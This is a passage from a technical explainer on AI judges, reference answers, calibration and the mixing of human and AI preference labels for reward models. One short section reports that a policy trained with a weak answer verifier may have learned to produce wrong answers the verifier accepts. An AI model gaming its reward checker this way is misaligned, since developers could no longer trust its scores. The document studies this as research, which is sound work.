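| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 79.9% | 83.9% |

Every judge improved, but only slightly. GPT-4o's gain of 1.6 points with RefEval is about five pairs. The team had also chosen the 23 prompts from those on which GPT-4o had made mistakes, so its score on them had little room to fall. The other judges' gains are better evidence, although those judges may have got many of the same pairs wrong.

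Lyu and colleagues released HREF, one of the five datasets, in 2024 with reference answers written by people. However, Shi and colleagues attribute the references in their own HREF tests to GPT-4o, so their results don't show what the human answers contribute. On HREF's pairs, the 11 judges averaged 82.7% with RefEval and 75.4% with the team's prompt without a reference. With HREF's own prompts, they averaged 79.2% with a reference and 77.3% without. Shi and colleagues note that Lyu and colleagues found an improvement when they gave a judge the human answers.

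### When one reference is too narrow

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on human-written references. It compares GPT-4's scores for texts from four kinds of task with people's scores. The table gives Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Reference adapted to the answer |
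|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Describing data in words | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Story endings | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

A human reference helped most with translation, where good answers tend to be similar. With story endings, it made the judge agree less with people. A story can end well in many ways, and a judge given one of them as a reference may mark down the others. Agreement fell further for a much smaller judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation with human judgements on stories dropped from 0.26 to 0.09.

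A model's reference can mislead in the same way. One prompt in the study asked for the right word group for "happy" and "joyful". People preferred the answer "Emotions" to "Happy -> Emotions", which covered only one of the words. GPT-4's reference called the two words synonyms. When GPT-4 judged the answers against this reference, it faulted both for not mentioning synonyms and chose "Happy -> Emotions". It had made the same choice without a reference, so the reference didn't correct the error and gave GPT-4 a new justification for it.

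A reference can also introduce a length bias. RefEval tells the judge to discourage content beyond the reference, so short references favour short answers. Suppose the developer in the running example adds short references and runs the judge again on the 500 shared pairs. The judge now wrongly chooses the longer answer in 30 pairs instead of 75, but wrongly chooses the shorter one in 70 instead of 25. Agreement with people is still 80%, but the judge prefers the longer answer in only 50% of pairs, compared with 58% for people. Training on its choices would teach the model to write answers that are too short, so the developer needs to check the direction of the errors again after adding references.

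Using several references reduces dependence on any one. Shi and colleagues had judges repeat each comparison with references from different models and took the majority verdict. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Showing three references in a single prompt worked less well than RefEval with one, although the prompts also differed in other ways. Voting cannot remove an error or preference that all the reference-writing models share.

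### Adapting the reference to the answers

RevisEval makes a new reference for each comparison. It picks one of the two candidates at random and asks a language model to improve it, using the other candidate as a guide. The judge then compares both original candidates with the improved version. The random choice matters because the reference will usually resemble the candidate it started from, so always revising the first candidate could lead the judge to favour it.

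For the "happy" and "joyful" prompt, the adapted reference was "Emotions", and the judge then agreed with people. Across three sets of preference comparisons, GPT-4 averaged 74.9% accuracy without a reference, 76.4% with its own direct answer as the reference and 78.1% with an adapted reference. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the direct answer lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 67.7%, while the adapted reference raised it to 72.9%. On LLMBar, where instructions often have one correct answer, the direct answer did slightly better than the adapted reference.

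On LLMBar, adapted references also made GPT-4's verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed 17.9% of verdicts without a reference and 7.9% with an adapted one. On AlpacaFarm, the rate barely changed, from 20.0% to 19.9%.

RevisEval needs two model calls per comparison, one to revise and one to judge. To check whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times without a reference and took a majority vote. This was 1 to 4 points less accurate than RevisEval on each dataset.

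However, no person contributes to an adapted reference. If a candidate contains a false claim that the revising model also treats as true, the claim can remain in the reference and appear to confirm the candidate. A developer still needs human labels to find out whether adapted references make the judge agree more with people on the intended task.

### Reference answers in reinforcement learning

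References can also guide a judge that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths problems in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. The reference is a correct final answer, so the results concern correctness rather than human preference. The judge reads the problem and the policy's solution, with or without the reference, then reasons about them and gives a score.

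Reference answers raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge by about 16 points, and a version trained for judging reached 92%. The team then used several judges to train a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, whose average score on five maths competitions started at 35.2.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Policy's score, no references | Policy's score, with references |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8 | 40.7 |
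| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for judging | 43.4 | 43.2 |

Giving the weak judge references led to a better policy, but giving them to the strong judges did not. This may be because the extra errors the strong judges made without references were mostly random rather than systematic. As with the PaLM 2 reward models, greater accuracy did not guarantee a better policy.

Over repeated rounds, policies can learn to exploit a judge that has no reference answer. Giving the judge a known correct answer should make this harder, but the judge must still compare the policy's answer with it correctly. Aggarwal and colleagues tested general-verifier, a small model that checks whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 83% of 168 difficult cases. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy with general-verifier lowered its average score across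 several maths and science benchmarks from 13.3 to 9.5. Training the same policy with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger checker that matched human judgements on 95% of the cases, raised the average from 13.3 to 31.8.

About 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted in those cases were wrong. The policy may have learned to produce the kinds of wrong answers that general-verifier accepts, although the paper does not establish this as the cause.

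### What human-written references cost

Writing a good answer is harder than choosing between two. If each prompt has only one pair, asking people to write references for the 9,500 pairs with only an AI label would probably cost more than asking them to label those pairs. References can cost less when a prompt has many candidates, because each reference can be reused. In Shi and colleagues' training method, one reference serves ten comparisons. If writing an answer costs five times as much as labelling a pair, the reference becomes cheaper than labels after five comparisons. It can also be used to judge new answers as the policy changes, whereas a preference label applies only to the pair that a person saw.

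These savings are worthwhile only on tasks where the reference improves the judge's agreement with people. Human-written references make most sense for questions with a narrow range of good answers, especially where the judge lacks the necessary knowledge. For stories and other open-ended writing, the money would probably be better spent on preference labels.

Developers can also ask experts to correct a model's reference answers, as Shi and colleagues did for 23 prompts. In the running example, they would naturally start with the 100 pairs on which people and the judge disagree. But a corrected reference helps only with its own prompt, so the judge would be unchanged on the other 9,500 pairs.

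## Fitting the judge to human labels

A developer has to change the judge itself to change the verdicts on all 9,500 pairs. The easiest change is to give it better instructions. Developers can also rescale the judge's probabilities, estimate a particular bias and subtract it, or train the judge's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A few hundred human labels may be enough for the first three methods, while published attempts at training used tens of thousands or more.

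### Better instructions and examples

Suppose the developer tunes the judge on 250 of the 500 shared pairs and keeps the rest for testing. The tuning pairs would include about 50 disagreements, mostly cases where the judge chose a longer answer that people liked less. The developer could tell the judge to give no credit for detail the user didn't request, then test the new instructions on the other 250 pairs.

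Bai and colleagues made a similar change while building Anthropic's assistant. They reworded some of the judge's principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers, and thought the trained assistant behaved better. They also found that using 16 principles instead of one made the reward model's scores more robust. Both findings are impressions from 2022 without published measurements, and neither change used human labels for harm. HD-Eval, a 2024 method that Cai and colleagues describe, uses human labels to work out which criteria a judge should apply and how to combine them.

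Another option is to show the judge pairs that people have already labelled. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. For each new pair, their system searched a human-labelled collection for similar pairs and put up to eight of them in the judge's prompt. Adding these examples to a labelling process that already combined people and AI judges raised agreement with the human labels from 87% to 93% on objective questions and from 77% to 84% on subjective ones. The test pairs came from the same collection as the examples, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar prompts.

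### Rescaling the judge's probabilities

A judge can pick the right answer and still be too sure of it. Suppose that on one group of pairs it gives its chosen answer a 95% chance of being better, but people agree only 80% of the time. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the judge's log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$p' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 80% are 1.39, so $T$ is about 2.1. The same $T$ turns 99% into 90% and 70% into 60%. In practice, a developer would choose the $T$ that makes the human labels most probable across all the shared pairs. With only one number to fit, a few hundred labels should be enough.

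Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so every verdict stays the same. The judge in the running example would still agree with people on 80% of pairs and still choose the longer answer too often. Logistic scaling can correct part of that lean because it adds an offset:

$$p' = \sigma\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + c\right)$$

Let $p$ be the judge's probability that the longer answer is better. If fitting to the human labels gives $a = 0.5$ and $c = -0.4$, a $p$ of 95% becomes 75%, and a $p$ of 60% becomes 45%, which reverses the verdict. The judge therefore chooses the longer answer only when $p$ is well above 50%.

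A developer can do something similar when the judge gives only verdicts. In the running example, the judge chose the longer answer in 340 of the 500 shared pairs, and people agreed in 265 of them, or 78%. It chose the shorter answer in the other 160, and people preferred the longer one in 25 of those, or 16%. The developer can therefore replace each verdict for the longer answer with 78% and each verdict for the shorter answer with 16%. These values average 58% across the shared pairs, which matches the human rate. Across the other 9,500 pairs they average 59%, whereas the raw verdicts favour the longer answer 70% of the time.

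The two values have margins of error of about 4 and 6 points. Each also averages over very different pairs, so a chemistry question and a request for a poem receive the same 78%. If people preferred short answers more often in a later batch, the 78% would be too high. A developer would need to check the rescaled probabilities on new human labels. Better probabilities would not by themselves show that the trained policy had improved.

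### Soft labels

To use these probabilities in training, developers need soft labels. A hard label records that one answer won, while a soft label records the probability $p$ that it is better. If $\Delta$ is the first answer's lead in score, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With a hard label, $p$ is 1 and training always pushes the lead higher, whereas with $p = 0.78$ the push stops at a lead of 1.27 points. Soft labels also limit the harm from mistakes. If the judge wrongly prefers a padded answer that trails by two points, a hard label pushes the policy toward that answer with a weight of 0.88. A soft label that gives the padded answer a 60% chance reduces the weight to 0.48.

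In the best-known early use of soft labels, in December 2022, Bai and colleagues reported "much better results" than with hard labels when their judge answered without reasoning first. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, and a test on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness supported this explanation.

When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, it usually named the better answer in its written reasoning, so its final probability was close to 0 or 100%. The team limited the probabilities to 20–80%, which helped slightly, and then to 40–60%, which helped more and gave what the paper calls "better and more robust behavior". Without the limits, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

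Bai and colleagues didn't fit these limits to human labels, so the limits aren't a form of calibration. A 60% limit gives a near-certain verdict the same label as one that barely exceeds 60%. It does reduce how far any one verdict can push two answers' scores apart, since training on a 60% label stops at a lead of 0.41 points. Smaller score gaps also push the policy less strongly away from its starting model, which could explain the milder responses. The paper reports the comparison only as a qualitative finding about the trained assistants. It gives no figures and doesn't test whether the limited labels matched people's preferences better.

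Developers can instead run a reasoning judge several times and count its verdicts. If it chooses one answer in 24 of 32 runs, the soft label is 75%. This takes more computation, and the result still needs calibration if the judge makes the same mistake in most runs.

### Separating position from preference with DIAL

Rescaling treats all of a judge's errors together. *DIAL* (Cai et al., September 2026) estimates position bias separately and then uses human comparisons to adjust for the remaining errors. The method has four steps.

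The first is to separate the judge's preference from its position bias. Each judge $k$ has its own position bias $b_k$, so its log-odds of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ are

$$s_{ki} - s_{kj} + b_k \ \text{ if } i \text{ comes first}, \qquad s_{ki} - s_{kj} - b_k \ \text{ if } i \text{ comes second}$$

Here $s_{ki}$ is the judge's score for item $i$. Suppose a judge chooses an item 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The log-odds are about 3 and 1. Their average is 2, which is the judge's preference without position bias and corresponds to choosing the item 88% of the time. Half their difference is 1, which is the position bias.

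A developer can estimate a judge's position bias, $b_k$, without showing it every pair in both orders. If the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named answer always shown first, adding the three log-odds cancels the answers' scores and leaves $3b_k$. This method can't isolate length bias because, unlike moving an answer, shortening it creates a different answer.

Next, Cai and colleagues combine the corrected scores from all the judges. They split these scores into a consensus, which some judges follow more strongly than others, and a smaller component on which the judges disagree. The items in their experiments were whole language models, so a score describes how highly a judge rates one model's answers in general.

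The third step fits the human scores. In its simplest form, DIAL assumes that they are a multiple of the consensus:

$$s_{\text{human}} = c\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of consensus scores, and $c$ is the only number to estimate from human comparisons. A larger $c$ means that people distinguish between the models more sharply. Like temperature scaling, this method can't correct the ranking, because a positive $c$ leaves it unchanged. If all the judges overrate models that pad their answers, the fitted human scores for those models will also be too high.

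The last step allows for that possibility by letting the human comparisons change the consensus. DIAL minimises the prediction error on human comparisons plus $\lambda$ times the error on judge verdicts. At $\lambda = 0$ the judges have no influence, while with a very large $\lambda$ DIAL fixes the consensus before using the human comparisons. It chooses $\lambda$ by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

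The paper's theory shows when using the consensus improves predictions. With 20 models, human comparisons alone must determine 19 scores (only differences between scores matter), whereas using the consensus leaves one number to fit. With $n$ human comparisons, the expected extra prediction loss is roughly $19/(2n)$ without the consensus, and $1/(2n)$ plus a fixed mismatch term when the consensus is used. At 500 comparisons, the consensus gives better predictions if the mismatch is below 0.018. At 5,000, the mismatch must be below 0.0018. A shared bias that does little harm in a small sample can therefore make the consensus worse than human labels alone in a larger one.

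Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on human votes left out of the fit. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 models, fitting scores to human votes alone failed in some random splits until the sample reached 800 votes. This can happen when a model wins every comparison in the sample, which makes its estimated score infinite. DIAL closely matched the held-out human ranking with fewer votes. When the team limited the judges to 2,000 verdicts in total, the adaptive version of DIAL improved as human votes increased, but the version with a fixed consensus hardly did. DIAL's lead over other calibration methods was small. One of those methods, which ranks the models from human votes and then adjusts the judges' scores to respect that ranking, came within 0.013 of DIAL's rank correlation at 800 votes or more, and did measurably better at 3,200.

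These tests used new votes but the same models that DIAL had already scored, and the team did not train a policy. In the running example, each answer may appear in only one pair, so there is no set of 20 items to score repeatedly. A developer could still run the judge on each pair in both orders, average the log-odds, and fit one multiplier to the human labels. That would remove position bias and overconfidence but leave the judge's excess preference for length.

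### Training a judge on its own reasoning

The methods described so far leave the judge's weights unchanged. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the judge on reasoning that it wrote itself. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is now an old and small model, but the paper's comparison between training methods is still useful.

The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. The team compares that verdict with the dataset's label. In the simpler version, they keep only the reasoning that led to a matching verdict, train the judge to reproduce it, and repeat the process. They need only the labels to select the reasoning, so nobody has to write explanations.

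The second version also uses the failures. It pairs reasoning that reached the recorded verdict with reasoning that didn't, then applies DPO to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

The team trained both versions on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 general pairs, and tested them on pairs held back from that dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety.

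| | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Trained only on matching reasoning | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Trained on matching and failed reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Trained to give a verdict without reasoning | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% |

Training the judge only on its successful reasoning had almost no effect. The judge was already right about two-thirds of the time, so this training may mostly have reinforced what it already did. Training it on the contrast between successful and unsuccessful reasoning added 6 points on familiar data and 4 on RewardBench.

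In one example of the kind of error that training corrected, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer was "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed. The trained judge chose the shorter answer because the user had asked for two species.

The source of the reasoning also mattered. Mahan and colleagues showed a model the correct verdict and asked it to write reasoning that led there. A judge trained on this reasoning did well on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but did worse on RewardBench than it had before training. The researchers suggest that the reasoning differed too much from what the judge would write on its own. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would have missed the problem.

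According to the paper's abstract, untrained judges perform 9–36% worse than Bradley-Terry reward models. The results imply that these are relative differences. On UltraFeedback, the untrained judge scored 67.8% and the reward model scored about 74%, which is 6 points, or 9%, higher. On UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic, the judge scored 68.8% and the reward model scored about 94%, which is 25 points, or 36%, higher. In both cases, the test data was like the reward models' own training data. When the team trained on UltraInteract and tested on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, while the untrained judge scored 76.6% and the judge trained on contrasting reasoning scored 87.2%.

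The gaps also don't directly measure distance from human judgement, because UltraFeedback's labels come from AI models, although Mahan and colleagues describe them as human preferences. The UltraFeedback experiment shows that a judge can learn to match another source of labels. The same method would work with human labels, but it is unclear how many it would need. A set of 500 is less than 1% of the size of UltraFeedback. The experiments measured only the judge's accuracy, so they don't show whether it would train a better policy.

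### Using human labels to guide AI labellers

Skywork-Reward-V2 applies human labels on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues began with public preference data, most of it written by AI models, and used people to help decide which labels to trust. Their process ran for eight rounds:

1. AI models describe each pair, noting the type of task, how objective or controversial the choice is, and what a good answer should contain.
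2. People check these notes for some of the pairs and label them. They may use search engines and AI assistants, but have to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI labels and tests it on the human ones.
4. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked data. It finds fewer when the reward model is right, and fewest when it is both right and confident.
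5. Several AI judges label those new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts. The system combines repeated verdicts from each judge, then combines the judges.

This produced about a million pairs. The team then trained a second reward model only on the pairs that people had checked and used it to screen tens of millions more. Under one rule, they kept a pair if its published label agreed with this second model and with either the main reward model or the AI judges. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

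People checked fewer than 500,000 of them, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. The true number may be much lower, since the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 over nine months. Either way, people checked less than 2% of the final set.

To find out what human guidance contributed, the team repeated the eight rounds on the same candidate pairs without it. The scores below are averages over reward model benchmarks. "Flipped" means the team also reversed the labels the process had rejected and added those pairs to the training set.

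| | Before the first round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI checking only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Human and AI checking | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| AI checking only, flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Human and AI checking, flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human involvement added about 5 points without flipping and 8.5 with it. Flipping added 4 points when people had taken part and almost nothing when they hadn't, which suggests that AI checking alone was poor at telling wrong labels from right ones. But human involvement here included both the pairs people labelled themselves and the examples that guided the AI judges. A smaller test of the first round separated the two. AI checking alone added 0.1 points, giving the AI judges human-labelled examples added 0.9 more than that, and human checking added 2.3.

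The quality of the human labels depended heavily on how much help annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The paper's "human annotation" is therefore the judgement of people with considerable AI help. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed guidelines can miss minority preferences, and they discarded pairs on which annotators couldn't decide.

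The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs in an internal held-out set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. It also matched human votes from Chatbot Arena slightly more often than a combined panel of the AI judges used for labelling (77.3% vs 75.7%), but the panel was more accurate on tasks with checkable answers (89.6% vs 83.4%). Fitting a model to preference labels seems to have helped more with predicting what people prefer than with judging what is correct.

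Liu and colleagues also trained policies, which most work on fitting judges does not do. With the new reward model, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks scored by AI judges, compared with 34.4 with the better of two older Skywork reward models. A policy based on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 52.3, up from 49.0. These gains come from the whole process, including far more training data. The team did not train a policy with a reward model built from AI checking alone, so it is unknown how much the human labels helped the policy.

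A developer with 500 human-labelled pairs can't reproduce this process. Even the paper's example of a modest budget includes $25,000 for 50,000 human-checked pairs. But the developer can draw examples for the judge's prompt from 250 of the labelled pairs, and use the other 250 to check whether the examples reduce the judge's preference for longer answers.

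## Pooling human and AI labels in one training set

The simplest way to use 500 human labels is to add them to the judge's 9,500 in the training set, without changing the judge or the training method. How much this helps depends on the share of human labels and the pattern of the judge's errors.

### What a pooled set teaches

Consider a group of pairs that look alike to the model in training, because all it can detect is that one answer is longer. People prefer the longer answer with probability $h$, and the judge prefers it with probability $j$. If people supply a share $a$ of the labels, the share of all labels that favour the longer answer is

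$$t = a\,h + (1-a)\,j$$

Over many such pairs, this has the same effect as giving each pair a soft label of $t$, so training stops changing the score gap when $\sigma(\Delta) = t$, where $\Delta$ is the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's. The model learns a weighted average of the human and AI preferences, and nothing in the loss favours the human one.

In the running example, people supply 5% of the labels, so $t = 0.05 \times 0.58 + 0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.694$. The human labels lower the preference for longer answers from 70% to 69.4%, while people's own rate is 58%. In Bradley-Terry points, the value of length falls from 0.85 to 0.82, compared with 0.32 from human labels alone. People would have to supply half of the labels to remove half of the judge's excess preference for length. Adding 10,000 more AI labels would halve the human share and raise $t$ to 69.7%.

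The pool needs a larger share of human labels when people and the judge prefer different answers. Suppose people choose a padded answer over a short one 40% of the time and the judge chooses it 80% of the time. If people supply a share $a$ of the labels, the padded answer wins $0.8 - 0.4a$ of the pool. That is below 0.5 only when people supply more than 75% of the labels. The table compares this judge with one whose errors are random. The second judge reverses people's choice in a random fifth of pairs, so it chooses the padded answer in $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 44\%$ of pairs.

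| Human share of the pool | Labels for the padded answer, biased judge | Labels for the padded answer, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 44% |
| 5% | 78% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% | 42% |
| 75% | 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

If the AI judge's errors are random, the short answer stays ahead whatever the share of human labels, so the developer can mix human and AI labels in any proportion. But adding a few human labels to a large pool does almost nothing to help when the judge has a systematic bias.

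One remedy is to count each human label several times. If each of the 500 labels counts 19 times, people and the judge have equal influence and $t$ falls to 64%. But the policy then learns from the same 500 pairs 19 times over, including any labelling mistakes and accidental features of those pairs.

The reward model averages human and AI labels only within groups of pairs it can't tell apart. In Anthropic's 2022 hybrid pool, people labelled only helpfulness and the AI judge labelled only harmlessness, so the reward model could learn each quality from a single source. A developer with 500 human labels can also use this by putting them all on one type of prompt where the judge is badly biased. If only 600 of the 10,000 pairs are of that type, people would label 83% of them, which is enough to overturn the judge in the example above. Papers on methods that choose which pairs people label, such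 as HyPER, have reported gains from mixing.

### What a label costs

The human share of a pool depends on prices, and human labels cost far more than AI labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 records. An AI-labelled pair cost them $0.0102 for helpful dialogue and $0.0194 for summaries, including text generation. For $100, a developer could buy 76 human-labelled dialogue pairs or about 9,800 AI-labelled ones.

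Judging accounted for nearly all of the price of the AI labels. The dialogue set cost $1,068, of which $16 paid for writing the conversations and answers. The rest paid for 32 verdicts on each pair from one judge, Qwen3-32B, with the answers in random order. On average, 92% of the verdicts on a dialogue pair and 88% on a summary pair matched the majority, so a single verdict would usually have given the same label, at about a twentieth of a cent per pair. The other 31 verdicts reduce the effects of randomness and position bias, but they can't remove a bias towards longer answers that appears in all 32.

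At these prices, a developer who splits a dialogue budget equally gets about 127 AI-labelled pairs for each human-labelled one, so people label less than 1% of the pool. If the developer spends 90% of the budget on human labels, the pool still has about 14 AI-labelled pairs for each human-labelled one. The human price could be well above or below $1.30, since estimates from the Skywork team and Lambert together range from $0.10 to more than $10. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their results for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions held.

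### Training on one source at a time

Banerjee and colleagues used these prices to compare label sources at equal spending. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on helpful dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the winning answers in its training pairs, then applied DPO using the same pairs. Another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's output with a reference answer on 2,048 prompts per task. The team spent $100 to $1,000 on each source and also tried $13,000 of human data, enough for 10,000 pairs.

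AI-labelled data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then results levelled off or declined. Olmo's win rate on dialogue fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think the limit was data quality, since a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the data and a single judge labelled it, so more labels of this kind would add little.

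Human data helped little at the same prices. On dialogue, spending up to $1,000 on HelpSteer3, a set of answers compared by trained annotators, barely changed the models' performance. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better than their best versions trained on AI labels, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data never matched AI labels, and a small amount did harm. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% with no training to 20% with 230 human-labelled pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

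The source of the human labels also mattered. After training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, all three models had lower win rates on dialogue than before training. The dataset's labels come from Reddit scores, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Restricting the topics and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score didn't solve the problem. Labels like these can make $h$ itself wrong in the pooled target.

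### Mixtures at $13,000

The team then spent $13,000 on mixtures, putting 95 to 99% of the money into human data. AI labels are so cheap that the rest still bought many AI-labelled pairs. At 95%, the dialogue mixture would contain 9,500 human-labelled pairs and about 64,000 AI-labelled ones, so people would have supplied 13% of the labels, compared with 44% at 99%.

For nearly every model and task, training on a mixture gave a lower average win rate than training on the better single source. In several cases, the mixtures did worse than both sources. Llama's summaries won 52 to 56% of comparisons when it was trained on mixtures, 59% when it was trained on human data alone, and 72% when it was trained on the best amount of AI-labelled data, which cost no more than $1,000. The closest to an exception was Qwen on dialogue. At two of the splits, the better of two runs slightly beat the best human-only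 average, but the average of the two runs did not.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. Dilution could explain a result between 59% and 72%, but not one below 59%. The length of the summaries also points to another cause. Models trained on mixtures wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens (word pieces), compared with 92 for models trained on AI-labelled data and 213 for those trained on human data. Averaging two length preferences would not produce summaries shorter than both. Imitating winning answers in two different styles may have disrupted the first stage of training, before the preference labels had any effect.

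The study changed the answers along with the labels. The AI-labelled pairs had newly generated conversations and answers, while the human-labelled pairs came from older datasets with different prompts and writers. If the AI-labelled data did better, that may be because its answers were better examples to imitate, even if its labels were no more accurate. To test the labels alone, researchers could have people and an AI judge label the same pairs, then train a model on each set of labels and on a mixture.

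There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. Two of the researchers checked the judge, gpt-oss-20b, on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on dialogue, and 78% and 66% on summaries. The researchers agreed with each other on 80% of the dialogues and 60% of the summaries. The judge agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, but with so few comparisons each figure has a margin of error of 12 points or more. An AI judge might also favour models trained on another AI judge's choices. Length does not seem to explain the advantage of AI-labelled data, since models trained on it wrote shorter outputs than those trained on human-labelled data on both tasks.

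The models were small, and the team trained each configuration only twice. The two runs gave similarly shaped curves, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps, though it could explain small differences between mixtures. The results can help a developer choose which kind of dataset to buy for a small model, but they are much weaker evidence on whether adding 500 human labels to 9,500 AI labels on similar pairs would help or hurt. The closest evidence on that question is still the older PaLM 2 summarisation test, in which adding AI labels to human ones made no significant difference.

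### Mixing when training a judge or reward model

Two studies from 2024 trained judge models on labels from mixed sources and measured their accuracy. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trained a Llama 3 70B judge on artificial pairs of answers, mixed in several proportions with human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2, and tested it on RewardBench. To make each artificial pair, a model wrote an answer to the user's question, then a good answer to a slightly different question. The second answer served as the losing one, so no judge had to pick a winner.

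| Artificial to human | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Artificial only | 83.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 85.8% |
| 2 to 1 | 83.3% |
| 1 to 1 | 84.2% |
| 1 to 2 | 85.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 84.7% |
| Human only | 85.6% |

The best mixtures beat human data alone by 0.2 points. Scores rose and fell with no pattern as the human share grew, which suggests much of the variation is chance. Repeating the training had a larger effect than mixing. When the team had the improved judge write new reasoning for the artificial pairs and trained again, accuracy reached 88.3% after five rounds, compared with 87.0% for the same process with human labels.

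Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, found that whether mixing helps can depend on how the AI-made pairs are produced. They compared ordinary AI labelling, in which PaLM 2 picks the better of two existing answers, with a method that sets the label before the second answer is written. A model writes one answer, the system sets whether the next should be better or worse, and the model rewrites the answer to match, for example by removing an important fact from a summary to make it worse. Deliberately making an answer worse is easier than weighing two answers that each have strengths, so fewer labels should be wrong.

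The team added each kind of pair to human-labelled data on question answering and summarisation, and trained up to four small reward models on each mixture. In all seven comparisons where the baseline was legible, adding ordinary AI labels lowered accuracy on held-out human labels, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. Adding the constructed pairs raised accuracy every time, by 0.8 to 4.7 points. The smallest differences would mean little on their own, but the direction of each effect was consistent.

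The pooled target helps to explain this result. Ordinary AI labels bias the reward model towards the judge's errors, while pairs with more reliable labels add information with less of that bias. But a model trained on the constructed pairs learns to recognise deliberate damage, and may do less well at comparing two honest attempts that differ slightly.

### When people and AI judges vote on the same pair

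A developer can collect several votes on each pair and record the majority, instead of giving each pair to one source. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, used two people and one AI judge to decide whether each advert asked for a given skill, so the AI judge's vote affects the result only when the two people disagree.

With one person and two AI judges, the judges can outvote the person whenever they make the same mistake. How often that happens depends on the correlation between their errors. If each judge is wrong at a rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong on a share $e^2 + \rho e(1-e)$ of pairs. Suppose each AI judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and each person on 10%, and that people's errors are unrelated to the judges' and to one another's:

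| Who votes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| One person | 10% |
| Two people and one AI judge | 4.6% |
| One person and two AI judges, unrelated errors | 7.2% |
| One person and two AI judges, error correlation 0.56 | 14.4% |

Adding two AI judges to one person makes the labels worse once the correlation between the AI judges' errors passes about 0.22. Current judges often exceed that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Smaller open models were less accurate, but their errors were less correlated, averaging 0.21 across ten judges.

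A common way to express the overlap is the effective number of votes:

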